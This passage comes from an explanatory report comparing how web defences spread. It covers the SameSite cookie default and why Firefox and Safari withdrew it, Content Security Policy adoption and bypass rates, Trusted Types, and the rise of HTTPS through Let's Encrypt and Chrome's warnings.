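They also measured what the change broke. Before the second rollout, they logged in to 211 of the top 500 sites and from each picked three cross-site requests that carried unlabelled cookies, 633 in all. When they returned in February 2021, developers had fixed 513, and the features behind the other 120 no longer worked. Advertising and tracking accounted for 93 of the broken requests. Only one of the 81 login requests was still broken. The sample was small and limited to popular English-language sites, which probably had more staff to make repairs than most sites.

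Some well-known sites could still be attacked. About 10% of the requests that changed a user's account on the top 1,000 sites used GET. The researchers tried 264 of these and could forge seven, across four sites. On Pixiv, a site for artists, an attacker could delete a user's drawings.

Other sites correctly used POST, but their servers also accepted the same instruction as a GET request, so an attacker could rewrite the request in the form that Lax allows. This worked for nine of the 602 requests the researchers tried. The six affected sites included PayPal, where an attacker could alter a user's invoices. On 40 of the 211 sites, an attacker's page could also detect whether a visitor was logged in, by opening the site in a new window and counting its frames or listening for its messages.

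The evidence suggests that the default blocked the most common form of CSRF on sites that had done nothing to prevent it, but it doesn't show that CSRF has been eliminated.

### Firefox and Safari turn back

Mozilla intended to follow Google. By May 2020 it had turned on the Lax default for everyone using Nightly, Firefox's earliest test version. That August, the Mozilla Hacks post *Changes to SameSite Cookie Behavior* told developers to prepare and said that Mozilla and Google were sharing reports of broken sites.

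The change reached ordinary users with Firefox 96 in early 2022 and immediately caused problems on some sites. ITPro's *Gov.uk site among those broken by Firefox cookie changes* reported problems with British government services. A support volunteer listed affected banks and university teaching sites in t.matsuu's discussion *Remove SameSite cookie related experimental features from about:preferences*, and said nobody yet knew why these sites worked in Chrome under the same default. Mozilla switched the feature off again in a minor update.

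Frederik Braun of Mozilla explained the decision in a comment that Willison (2024), a software developer, reproduced on his blog. Braun said the Lax default would break too many sites without the two-minute exception, but the exception would allow many of the attacks that the default was meant to stop. Firefox's engineers also found it hard to diagnose a website's cookie problems from the browser.

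Mozilla instead put its effort into Total Cookie Protection, which keeps a separate set of cookies for each site the user visits. This stops a bank's usual cookies from reaching a bank frame hidden in an attacker's page. It doesn't stop them from being sent with a form that takes the whole tab to the bank, because the bank is then the site the user is visiting.

Mozilla closed the project in 2024. A later reply in baku's bug report, *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, said that Mozilla had no plans to try again in 2025 and that the change was "definitely not a priority". An answer on Mozilla's help forum, Mozilla Support, indicates that Firefox 149 still lacked the default in 2026.

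Apple's attempt was shorter. Wolfe (2024), in *Update remaining tests to conform to new SameSite=Lax by default cookie behavior*, confirmed that Apple had deliberately made Lax the default in test versions of iOS 18 and macOS Sequoia. Chon (2024), in *iOS 18 does not allow a client application to specify SameSite=None*, reported that this broke logins in an organisation's own iPhone app. The app placed a login cookie on the phone for use across two domains. Apple's tools for app developers offered only Lax and Strict, so the app had always left the setting blank to get None. Once blank meant Lax, the app had no way to set None.

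Other companies reported the same fault after iOS 18 came out, and one described "significant customer impact". Apple restored the old default in iOS 18.0.1 in early October 2024. Later that month, its engineers reversed the browser tests that had expected Lax (Viduya, 2024, *Undo test changes expecting SameSite=Lax cookies by default*), which suggests they did not plan to try again soon. web.dev's *SameSite cookies explained* lists the Lax default as unsupported in Safari and, in Firefox, as off unless the user changes a setting.

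The specification that standards officials approved in December 2025 treats unlabelled cookies as Lax, but two of the main browser makers have tried that rule and withdrawn it. Compagna and colleagues estimated that 51.6% of users had a browser with the Lax default, counting only Chrome and Edge. That share meets the "on by default" milestone but is far short of near-universal coverage.

### Nineteen years or four

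The most widely used browser gained a default defence against CSRF 19 years after Watkins's message and four years after the 2016 draft, or slightly more if earlier versions of the draft count. For the first three of those four years, the defence was opt-in and hardly anyone used it. The change of default took little more than a year from announcement to full release.

The longer figure overstates how long users went without protection, because frameworks were adding tokens well before 2020. The shorter one leaves out Request Rodeo, which showed in 2006 that software on the user's side could strip the cookies. Counting from 2006, browsers took 14 years to block the attack by default.

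| Milestone | Date | Years since the attack was described | Years since the 2016 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack described | 2001 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Defence specified | 2016 | 15 | 0 |
| First shipped | 2016, in Chrome 51 | 15 | 0 |
| On by default | August 2020, in Chrome | 19 | 4 |
| Near-universal | Not reached by 2026 | 25 so far | 10 so far |

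## Why is Content Security Policy still optional and usually weak?

Chrome could block most forged requests by default because a browser can identify which site a request comes from. But a browser can't distinguish a script injected through XSS from one the site's developers wrote, so CSP relies on the site to list what may run. More than 26 years after the first public warning about XSS, almost four in five sites have no policy, and most existing policies wouldn't stop an injected script.

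### What the browser does with a policy

Suppose a shop publishes customer reviews without cleaning them, and its server sends this header with every page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://cdn.example; object-src 'none'
```

The first rule is an allowlist that permits scripts from the shop's own origin and from cdn.example, a service that hosts popular code libraries. The second rule bans plugins, which could also run code.

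An attacker posts a review containing a script. The script is inline, meaning it is written into the page rather than loaded from an address. The policy allows only scripts from the two listed sources, so when another customer opens the page, the browser refuses to run it. If a later review loads a script from evil.example, the browser blocks that too. The shop still has a bug, but the attacker can no longer use it in these ways.

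The browser also blocks the shop's own inline scripts. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016), a study of policies across the web, lists what developers must replace: script blocks in the page, code attached to buttons, links that contain code, and functions that turn text into code. Some of this code comes from templates and frameworks rather than from the developers themselves. The shop can avoid the work by adding the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which permits every inline script, including the attacker's.

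A nonce is a safer way to keep using inline scripts. Each time the server sends the page, it generates a random value and puts it in the header and in the tag of every script the developers approved. The browser runs only scripts with the matching value. An attacker who posts a script in a review can't know that value in advance, so the script won't run. For a script whose text never changes, the policy can instead list a hash, a short value computed from that text.

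Scripts often load more scripts. For example, an advertising script may fetch several others from addresses the shop has never seen. The keyword `strict-dynamic` extends trust from a script with a nonce to any scripts it adds. This saves a lot of rewriting, but an attacker who can influence what a trusted script loads may still be able to run malicious code.

The table also includes an attack through JSONP, an old method of sharing data by wrapping it in a JavaScript function call. Many JSONP services let the requester choose the function's name, and an attacker can put code there instead.

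| Script on the shop's page | Allowlist | Allowlist plus `unsafe-inline` | Nonce plus `strict-dynamic` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's script in the text of a review | Blocked | Runs | Blocked |
| Attacker's script from evil.example | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Attacker's code returned by a JSONP service on cdn.example | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| Shop's own inline script | Blocked | Runs | Runs if it has the nonce |
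| Script that the shop's approved advertising code loads | Runs only if its source is listed | Runs only if its source is listed | Runs |

### From a warning in 2000 to a standard in 2013

The CERT Coordination Center and four US government security bodies published the first formal account of XSS, *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02 Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests*, in 2000. Browser makers first tried to solve the problem without involving websites. Braun's *With Carrots & Sticks* (2025) recounts that XSS was the flaw most often reported to Microsoft by 2008, which led the company to build its XSS filter. The filter looked for suspicious code in a page's address and removed it, which sometimes created XSS holes in sites that had been safe, including Google's. Chrome's version was so easy to evade that Google stopped treating evasions as security bugs, and researchers later found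 that it too could make safe sites vulnerable.

CSP avoids this guesswork because the site declares what it trusts. Braun, who manages Firefox's application security team, traces CSP to an earlier idea at Mozilla called Content Restrictions. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) dates its development to 2010, and eWeek reports that Mozilla and others had been implementing forms of it since at least that year. It became a W3C standard in 2013. Version 2 added nonces and hashes, and work on version 3 added `strict-dynamic` in 2016.

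| Milestone | Date | Years since the CERT warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack described | February 2000 | 0 |
| Defence specified | About 2010; formal standard in 2013 | About 10 |
| First shipped | 2010 or soon after | About 10 |
| On by default | Never | 26 so far |
| Near-universal | Not reached; 21.9% of sites in 2025 | 26 so far |

### How policies fail

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google searched an index of about 106 billion web addresses for CSP and found it on about 1.7 million hostnames. A million of those belonged to five shopping platforms that reused a few policies, so the team counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011.

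Of these policies, 22,425 were in force and tried to restrict scripts. An attacker could bypass 94.68% of them. The most common reason was `unsafe-inline` without a nonce, which appeared in 87.63%. About a fifth allowed scripts from any address.

The team then examined the 2,437 policies without these obvious mistakes and could still bypass 51% of them. Some failed only because they didn't restrict plugins such as Flash, which browsers no longer run, but about 40% allowed a site with an exploitable JSONP service. The median policy that restricted scripts listed 12 hosts, and the team could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. They found a usable weakness on 14 of the 15 most commonly listed hosts, although two of these weaknesses worked only if the policy also allowed text to be run as code.

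These weaknesses are hard to remove because a JSONP service is harmless to the company that runs it and becomes a problem only when another site puts that company's address on an allowlist. The researchers estimated that attackers could still bypass 66% of policies even if the ten worst hosts removed the two features the researchers had tested for. They looked for only a few kinds of weakness, so their totals are lower bounds. They concluded that nobody could keep a long allowlist safe and proposed `strict-dynamic` as a replacement.

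Roth and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 leading sites, and found that their operators struggled for years to restrict scripts. If an allowlist included a domain that had expired, or a misspelled one that nobody owned, an attacker could register it and serve scripts that the policy allowed.

Roth and colleagues then contacted and surveyed site operators. They found that many had tried CSP and given up because it seemed too complex, without learning that some parts were easy to use. CSP's framing rule, for example, takes little work and has a clearer specification than the older X-Frame-Options header, but sites were adopting X-Frame-Options faster. The difficulty of restricting scripts had put operators off CSP as a whole.

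### Policies in 2025 and 2026

Adoption has since grown quickly. Scott Helme, the founder of Report URI, has crawled the top million sites every day since 2016. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* uses his data to show that about 1,400 sites had a policy that year. By June 13, 2026, 170,057 did, or 21% of the sites that responded. The *Security* chapter of the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of websites, reports 21.9% for 2025, up from 18.5% in 2024.

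But many of these policies don't restrict scripts. In the Web Almanac's data, the two most common instructions each appear in about half of all policies. One tells the browser to load content over HTTPS, and the other limits which sites may frame the page. Both are useful, but neither would stop the script in the shop's review.

The Web Almanac found `unsafe-inline` in 92% of policies that had a script rule, while Helme found it in 46.8% of all policies. The different denominators could explain this gap. If 51 of every 100 policies had a script rule, and 92% of those contained `unsafe-inline`, the total would be 47 of the 100, almost exactly Helme's result. The samples must differ in other ways too, because nonces appear in about 20% of the Web Almanac's script policies but in 24.7% of all Helme's policies, where the same arithmetic would predict about 10%.

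Both figures somewhat overstate the number of weak policies. Modern browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when the policy also has a nonce or a hash, and careful sites include it only to support very old browsers. But even if every script policy with a nonce in the Web Almanac's data also had `unsafe-inline`, about 72% of script policies would still have `unsafe-inline` and no nonce. A few of those may be safe because they use hashes. In Helme's crawl, 41,936 sites had a policy with a nonce, about 5% of those that responded.

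Report URI, which sells a service for monitoring policies, argues that keeping `unsafe-inline` can be a rational choice. To remove it, a site's developers need to know every inline script on every page, including tags that the marketing team added. If they miss one, they may break the checkout page. CSP's report-only mode helps because the browser lets everything run and reports what it would have blocked, but someone still has to read the reports, make the changes and switch the policy to enforcement.

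### Trusted Types

A nonce policy is less suited to stopping DOM-based XSS, where the site's own script turns an attacker's text into code. A search page might read the search term from its address and write it into the page with `innerHTML`, a browser feature that interprets text as HTML. The attacker only has to send the victim a link with code in place of the search term.

According to *Trusted Types*, a Google report (Kotowicz, 2021), about 60 browser functions can turn text into code. The report cites research in which 70% of the web applications tested used one of them, `eval`, in their own code. Many policies therefore have to permit `eval`.

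A site can turn on Trusted Types, an extension of CSP, with the instruction `require-trusted-types-for 'script'`. These functions then reject ordinary text and accept only special objects, which the developers create in a few places where their code cleans or checks the text. A security reviewer can concentrate on those places instead of reading the whole application.

Adopting Trusted Types can be manageable even in a large program. An automated check of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, found 108 violations in nearly a million lines of code. Three-quarters were trivial to fix, and the editor has enforced Trusted Types since January 2021.

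Browser support for Trusted Types took much longer. W3C's technical reviewers received the proposal in September 2017 (W3C TAG, *Trusted Types*). Chromium added it in version 83 in May 2020 (Patrick, *Request for Position*), and W3C published the first public draft, *Trusted Types* (2022), more than two years later. Safari 26 already supported the feature by December 2025, when Frédéric Wang announced Mozilla's plan to ship it. In February 2026, Schuster and Braun's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* reported that Firefox had added it in version 148, nearly six years after Chrome.

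Wang described the feature as on "by default" in Firefox, but Firefox obeys the instruction only if a site sends it. Helme found the instruction on 318 sites, or 0.2% of those with a policy. It looks far more common when measured by traffic, because large sites use it. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* reports it on roughly one in ten Chrome page loads, including pages that only test it. The Web Almanac found one Trusted Types policy, with a reporting address that mentions Android, in 12% of mobile policies and could not explain why.

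### Google's results

The best evidence that CSP can work comes from Google. The company had good reason to want it, having paid outside researchers more than $1.2 million for XSS bugs in two years, according to *Reshaping web defenses with strict Content Security Policy* (Janc, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016). By July 2024, more than 900 of its applications enforced a policy based on nonces or hashes, and about 600 enforced Trusted Types, according to *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security* (Weichselbaum, 2024).

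Google did this mainly by taking the work away from individual product teams. Weichselbaum, who leads its web security team, warned that asking hundreds of teams to add a policy would probably produce policies attackers could bypass. Google instead built a strict policy into the frameworks its developers use, which add the nonces automatically. For older applications, security engineers collected violation reports, fixed the most common problems across many products at once, and turned enforcement on gradually. In 2023 alone, 166 more services began enforcing a strict policy.

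XSS's share of Google's bug rewards fell from 30% in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, according to Google figures cited by Report URI. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*, a talk by Google security engineer Bjarki, puts the 2018 share at more than a third. The share would also fall if Google paid more for other kinds of bug.

Bug counts are more informative. In a 2024 account of its security work, Google reported that XSS bugs in its core products had fallen by 90% over a decade. Hundreds of applications built on its hardened frameworks had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the previous three years. No one had ever found an XSS bug in the code of Google Photos, which had used such frameworks from the start.

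CSP isn't solely responsible, because the same frameworks also replace risky functions and check code before release. Some evidence of CSP's own contribution comes from an earlier stage, when it covered about 62% of Google's outgoing traffic. Google engineers told eWeek that it had blocked more than 60% of XSS attempts in 2018.

Kotowicz reported in 2021 that no DOM-based XSS had appeared in the more than 130 services that had adopted Trusted Types. A study of earlier bugs more cautiously estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of the DOM-based XSS that Google's code checks had missed. Most of the rest came from faulty sanitization code, the old AngularJS framework, and exceptions Google had made for old code.

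Report URI found strict policies using nonces with `strict-dynamic` at companies other than Google, including Dropbox, Klarna and Monzo. These companies have security staff, but a small shop that runs bought-in software and a dozen marketing tags has nobody to do the same work. Even Google's homepage still had its strict policy in report-only mode when Report URI checked.

### Could browsers protect every site?

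Weichselbaum says the ideal fix for a web security flaw is a new default, and calls an opt-in like CSP "Plan B" for cases where a new default would break existing sites. Blocking inline scripts everywhere would break many sites, since most sites with a script policy still allow inline scripts. Braun considers CSP "a failure in solving XSS for the masses" and wants browsers to take over preventing XSS.

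Braun's proposal begins with DOM-based XSS. Firefox 148 also introduced `setHTML`, which developers can choose to use instead of `innerHTML` to remove anything in the text that could run as code. He suggests that browsers could later make `innerHTML` do the same by default and let sites that need the old behaviour opt out. Firefox already does something similar for its own menus and settings pages, and Mozilla has received far fewer reports of security bugs there since.

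This would protect sites whose developers had done nothing, as the SameSite default did. It would not help the shop if its server writes reviews directly into the page, because the attacker's script would arrive as part of the page without passing through `innerHTML`.

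## How did encrypted connections become the default?

HTTPS is the only one of the four fixes whose measured coverage has passed 90%. It protects the connection between a browser and a website from others on the network, while the other three fixes defend against hostile pages and scripts. Websites adopted HTTPS slowly for about two decades, mostly for logins and payments, and then quickly from about 2015 to 2020. Chrome did not start asking users before opening an unencrypted public site until 2026, after most sites had adopted HTTPS, so the last two milestones came in reverse order.

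| Milestone | Date | Years since the 1995 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Attack described | No single date, since eavesdropping on networks is older than the web | Not applicable |
| Defence specified | 1995, in a draft from Netscape | 0 |
| First shipped | Mid-1990s, by Netscape | About 0 |
| Near-universal | About 2020, by page loads in Chrome | About 25 |
| On by default | October 2026, in Chrome | 31 |

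### What someone on the network can do

Suppose a customer in a café opens a shop's website over plain HTTP. The request travels as readable text through the café's Wi-Fi, an internet provider and several other networks. Anyone who controls one of these networks can read any password or card number the customer sends. They can also copy the session cookie and use the customer's account without the password.

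Anyone who can intercept an unencrypted page can also change it. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017) cite reports from 2014 and 2015 of cable companies inserting advertisements, of Verizon adding tracking identifiers to its mobile customers' requests, and of the "Great Cannon", a Chinese system that put malicious code into passing traffic. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the browser treats the inserted code as the site's own. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) explain that an attacker who intercepts even one unencrypted page can send the browser to any page they like.

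HTTPS encrypts the traffic, detects changes to it, and checks that the browser has reached the right server. Without that check, the attacker in the café could pose as the shop, set up an encrypted connection with the customer, and read everything before passing it on.

The check relies on a certificate, a file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the file. According to the software magazine Increment, the server sends its certificate when the browser connects, and the browser checks the signature against a built-in list of trusted authorities. Browser makers can change what they accept, and Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets March 2027 as the end date for one widely used type of authority key.

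Most certificates prove only that the applicant controlled the domain name. A scammer who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. Aas, Barnes and colleagues note in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that by some measures more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS. Some certificate authorities also check a company's registration documents, but research has found that users don't notice the difference. HTTPS also doesn't stop cross-site scripting (XSS), and someone on the network can usually still see which site a person is visiting.

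### The slow period

Netscape introduced HTTPS mainly to protect payments and logins. It used an encryption protocol called SSL, which TLS later replaced. Sites that sold nothing and had no accounts had little reason to use HTTPS, and even sites with accounts often encrypted only the login page.

Certificates were expensive. In mid-2015 the five largest authorities that charged for them asked an average of $178 a year to cover one domain, and $766 for a certificate that also covered its subdomains. One authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. That fee became a problem in 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace their certificates.

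The work of setting up HTTPS also put people off. An administrator had to choose a certificate, generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, wait for approval, and configure the server, then repeat the process every year or so. In usability studies, installation alone often took more than an hour. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. About 13% were configured so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site. Operators let about a fifth of certificates expire before renewing them.

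Some sites couldn't switch on their own. Because of the ban on mixing HTTPS and HTTP, a newspaper that moved to HTTPS could lose its advertising until its advertisers moved too. Helme, whose later crawls measured CSP, considered advertising one of the biggest obstacles. He also noted that many hosting companies charged extra for HTTPS.

Encryption has a negligible effect on a site's speed with modern software, although operators had worried that it would slow their sites down. When Google moved YouTube to HTTPS, playback improved for most users, because other equipment on the network could no longer interfere with the video.

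Felt and colleagues cite a 2014 study of a home internet provider in which HTTPS accounted for 44.3% of connections but only 13.8% of downloaded data. This may be because large files such as videos still travelled over HTTP.

### Growth after 2015

In 2015, between 30% and 45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, depending on the user's operating system. By about 2020 the range was 95% to 99%, and it has barely changed since.

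Smaller sites lagged well behind. In February 2017, when most desktop browsing already used HTTPS, Felt and colleagues found that only 40% of the top million sites supported it and 10% sent visitors to it automatically. The security company Duo reported that in July 2018 about 73% of page loads were secure, but more than half of the top million sites were not. The Web Almanac found that 95.6% of home pages in its mobile crawl used HTTPS in 2024 and 97.3% in 2025. Sites therefore also passed 90% some time after 2018.

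Even the share of page loads that use HTTPS depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and then read the same nine HTTP pages. The first opens each result in a new tab, so one page load in ten is secure. The second returns to Google after each result, so half the page loads are secure.

The same team made forecasts by extending the trends of early 2017. They expected almost all leading sites to use HTTPS within a year and a half, and smaller sites to need five more years unless a new tool or service sped them up. By July 2018, 83 of the 100 leading sites that Google tracked used HTTPS by default, so the first forecast was slightly too optimistic. The second is harder to check, but it's consistent with the Web Almanac's figures.

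### Early pressure on websites

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that collected session cookies on open Wi-Fi networks. It listed people nearby who were using sites such as Facebook and Twitter, and one click opened their accounts. Security engineers already knew about the attack, but Firesheep let anyone carry it out. Twitter turned HTTPS on for all its users in February 2012, but Gmail had done so in January 2010, before Firesheep existed.

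From June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, showed that intelligence agencies were collecting internet traffic in bulk. Felt and colleagues say that reports of surveillance and tampering prompted companies to promote HTTPS together, and they attribute its growth among leading sites partly to public demand. They didn't measure the effect of the Snowden disclosures. The founders of Let's Encrypt had already begun working together in May 2013, so the disclosures can't explain how that project began.

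Google started giving encrypted sites a boost in its search rankings in August 2014, and in December 2015 it began indexing the HTTPS version of pages by default, according to VentureBeat. This gave almost every site a commercial reason to switch, but a weak one, as Google called the boost "very lightweight". Twenty months after the boost began, only 5% of the top million sites sent visitors to HTTPS automatically.

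In 2015 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS on their websites. The order applied only to federal sites, a small part of the web, and any influence it had on other sites is hard to measure.

### Free certificates from Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public on December 3, 2015. It grew out of two projects under way in 2012, one at Mozilla and the other at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Its certificates are free, and both requesting and issuing them are automated.

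A program on the shop's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for the shop's domain. Let's Encrypt then tests whether the program controls the site. In one common test, it gives the program a value to publish at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it takes this as evidence of control and issues the certificate. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires. Let's Encrypt made its certificates last only 90 days, partly so that operators would automate renewal.

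Aas and colleagues, who built Let's Encrypt, argue that it had to be both free and automatic. It spent only about $3 million in 2018 and could not have paid staff to check millions of applications. Hosting companies would have struggled to automate certificates they had to buy one at a time. About 200 of them built Let's Encrypt into their systems, and some turned on HTTPS for every customer. WordPress did this for more than a million domains in 2016, according to the security company Pindrop, and the site owners didn't have to do anything.

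Browsers didn't have to change either. An existing authority, IdenTrust, vouched for the new certificates, so nearly every browser accepted them from the start. An alternative called DANE, which stored information about a site's key in the domain name system, needed support from both browsers and websites. Neither side had a reason to go first, and no major browser had adopted DANE by 2019, seven years after it was published.

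By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates and had more valid certificates than all other authorities combined. Among about 141,000 sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015, the share without HTTPS fell from 44% in September 2015 to 14% in January 2019.

Let's Encrypt was responsible for only part of that fall. In 2019, 75% of the long-popular sites that used it had previously had a certificate from another authority. Most of its users overall were new to HTTPS, but these were mainly small sites with little traffic. Among Firefox beta users, only 3.6% of new secure connections used a Let's Encrypt certificate.

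The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG, 2019), which runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the share of page loads that were encrypted rose from 39% to over 80% in the four years after it issued its first certificates. Most of that increase must have come from larger sites with certificates from other authorities, which were charging as much as before, or more, in 2019. Let's Encrypt mattered most for the millions of small sites that might otherwise have stayed on HTTP.

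### New features and "Not secure" labels

Browser makers also made HTTP less useful by restricting some new features to HTTPS, including push notifications and service workers, which let a site work offline. In April 2016 Chrome 50 also stopped HTTP pages from asking for a user's location. Felt and colleagues think the new features help explain why the share of leading sites using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. These restrictions gave a simple blog that needed none of the features no reason to switch.

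Chrome then began to warn users about HTTP pages, which it had previously marked with a neutral icon. Google (2016) cited studies in which users did not take a missing "secure" icon as a warning. Because the studies also found that people stop noticing warnings they see too often, Google started with the most sensitive pages and added others as HTTP became rarer.

| Chrome version | Date | Pages labelled "Not secure" |
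|---|---|---|
| 56 | January 2017 | HTTP pages with password or card fields |
| 62 | October 2017 | Also HTTP pages where the user enters data, and all HTTP pages in Incognito mode |
| 68 | July 2018 | All HTTP pages |

The first label provides the clearest evidence that any of these measures worked. Google's *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* (2017) reported that the share of desktop page visits going to HTTP pages with password or card forms had fallen by 23% by late April 2017. Some of those sites would have moved to HTTPS anyway. But HTTPS's share of desktop browsing grew by just over ten percentage points in all of 2016. If HTTP began that year with around half of browsing, its share fell by only about a fifth. The 23% fall was larger and took only about three months, which suggests that the label, or its announcement in September 2016, led sites to switch sooner.

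Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018) reports that the encrypted share of Chrome traffic on Android rose from 42% to 76% in the nearly two years between that announcement and the labelling of all HTTP pages. Over the same period, the number of leading sites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83 out of 100. Let's Encrypt was also expanding rapidly then, so these figures don't isolate how much the labels contributed.

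The effects of the different pushes for HTTPS can't be cleanly separated, because most of them overlapped and reached the whole web at once, leaving no similar group of sites for comparison. Felt and colleagues credit public demand and the new features for the growth among leading sites, and Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms for the growth among smaller ones. Their judgment is informed, but several of them worked for Google or Mozilla, which were promoting HTTPS.

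HTTPS use also differed between countries. In February 2017, 77% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in the United States, compared with 55% in Japan and 44% in South Korea. All three countries had the same browser and access to the same free certificates. The researchers suggested that culture, older technology or cryptography laws might explain the differences, but had no data to decide between them.

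### HSTS

A site can support HTTPS and still leave a visitor's first request exposed. When someone typed a shop's address, browsers used to try HTTP first, and the shop's server then redirected them to HTTPS. An attacker on the same network, such as one in a café, could intercept that first request, remove the redirect, and keep the customer on HTTP while talking to the shop over HTTPS.

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which the IETF published as a standard in November 2012, lets a site prevent this. The site sends a header telling the browser to use only HTTPS on later visits for a set period, most often a year. The first visit remains exposed because the browser has not yet received the header. To protect that visit, a site can ask to join a "preload" list that comes with the browser.

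Felt and colleagues found HSTS on 1% of the top million sites in April 2016 and 3% in February 2017. By 2025, when the standard was 13 years old, the Web Almanac found it on 36% of mobile pages, and about 22% of the headers included the preload instruction. Like CSP, HSTS protects only the sites whose operators turn it on, although it takes far less work. The risk is that if a site's certificate expires, a browser that has stored the site's HSTS instruction won't let visitors click past the error, so the operator has to be sure that renewals will work.

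Chrome, Firefox and Safari now try HTTPS first even without the header. This protects people from simple eavesdropping, but an attacker who blocks the HTTPS attempt may still be able to make the browser fall back to HTTP.

### Chrome asks first

In 2022 Chrome introduced an optional setting called "Always Use Secure Connections", which makes the browser try HTTPS for every site and ask the user before falling back to HTTP. The "Not secure" label was weaker because it appeared only after the browser had connected, when an attacker might already have read or changed the data. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) adds that the label never appeared for an HTTP address that immediately redirected to another page.

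Turning the setting on for everyone would have caused too many warnings while HTTP was common. After HTTPS growth levelled off, a few percent of page visits still used HTTP, and most Chrome users regularly visited HTTP pages. Thompson and colleagues found that the largest source of this traffic was private sites, such as a router's settings page at 192.168.0.1 or a company's internal pages. Like the home devices affected by Chrome's local network rules, these sites can't easily get trusted certificates.

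Private sites are also less risky, since an attacker has to be on the same local network. In 2024 Google therefore added a version of the setting that warns only about public sites. When private sites were excluded from the count, the HTTPS share rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows, and it was over 99% on Android and Mac.

Google contacted the companies responsible for the most remaining HTTP traffic. Many could switch to HTTPS fairly easily but had never paid attention to the problem, often because they used HTTP only for a brief redirect that nobody saw. Chrome's local network permission also made it possible for sites that set up devices on a home network to switch.

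Google then tested the public-site warnings on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome limited the warnings by not repeating them for HTTP sites that a user visited regularly.

Given these results, Google announced in October 2025 that the setting would become the default a year later. Chrome 147 would first turn the warnings on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Enhanced Safe Browsing, a stricter security mode. 窓の杜 (2026), a Japanese software news site, reported that Chrome 154 reached desktop users on September 22 with the warnings on by default. On October 21, 2026, Google announced that the warnings now covered everyone. The setting took four years to go from an option to the default, the same as SameSite in Chrome.

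*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Google's early figures from the full release. Nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, fewer than 1% saw three or more, and warnings were even less common on phones. Once a user has approved a site, Chrome asks again only if they haven't visited it for at least two weeks. Users can continue to an HTTP site or turn the warnings off. Google says Chrome is the first browser to make this protection the default for all users.

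## What sped adoption up, and what stalled it?

At first, each website had to set up HTTPS for itself, as with CSP. Hosting companies and certificate authorities later took over most of that work, and HTTPS adoption passed 90%. Nobody could do the same for CSP, because only a site's own developers know which scripts belong on its pages. About a fifth of sites have a CSP policy. Across the four cases, adoption was fastest where a few companies could act for everyone else.

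| | Same-origin refinements | SameSite | CSP | HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Browser makers, though each site had to forbid framing itself | Browser makers, and sites that need their cookies on other sites' pages | Every site | Every site, its advertisers and a certificate authority |
| What broke | Little for visited links; home and office devices for the local network rule | Some logins, advertising and tracking | Any script the developers overlooked | Pages that loaded content over HTTP |
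| Who bore the cost | Mostly browser makers | Advertisers, login providers and sites that had to make repairs | Each site's developers | Site owners at first, later also hosting companies and Let's Encrypt |
| Could one vendor force it? | Yes, in its own browser | Chrome did; Firefox and Safari withdrew | No | Only once most sites had switched |
| Did partial adoption help? | Yes, people using that browser | Yes, people using Chrome | Yes, on sites with a strict policy | Yes, visitors to each site that switched |

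Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially since the factors tend to occur together. For example, a change that needs action from every site also places a burden on every site. But the comparison is evidence against some simple explanations.

The amount of breakage alone doesn't explain which changes survived. In 2016 West judged a ban on contacting local addresses infeasible, although it would have affected less than 1% of page views. Google kept the SameSite default even though it broke nearly a fifth of the cross-site requests that Khodayari and Pellegrino followed. The two figures measure different things, but the damage also differed in kind. Most of the requests broken by SameSite served advertising or tracking, so visitors were unlikely to miss them, and a site could usually restore one by labelling a cookie. The owner of a ten-year-old printer would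 have had no similar way to undo the damage from the local-address ban.

A browser maker's determination wasn't enough either. Chrome kept the Lax default, while Firefox and Safari tried it and gave up. Market share probably explains part of the difference. A site that breaks in Chrome loses many of its visitors until someone repairs it, but people who find it broken in a smaller browser can switch to Chrome.

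Partial adoption helped someone in all four cases, so that benefit can't explain why some fixes spread faster than others. Its importance is clearer from DANE, the failed alternative to ordinary certificates, because neither browsers nor websites gained anything from adopting it until the other did.

### Provider defaults and manual settings

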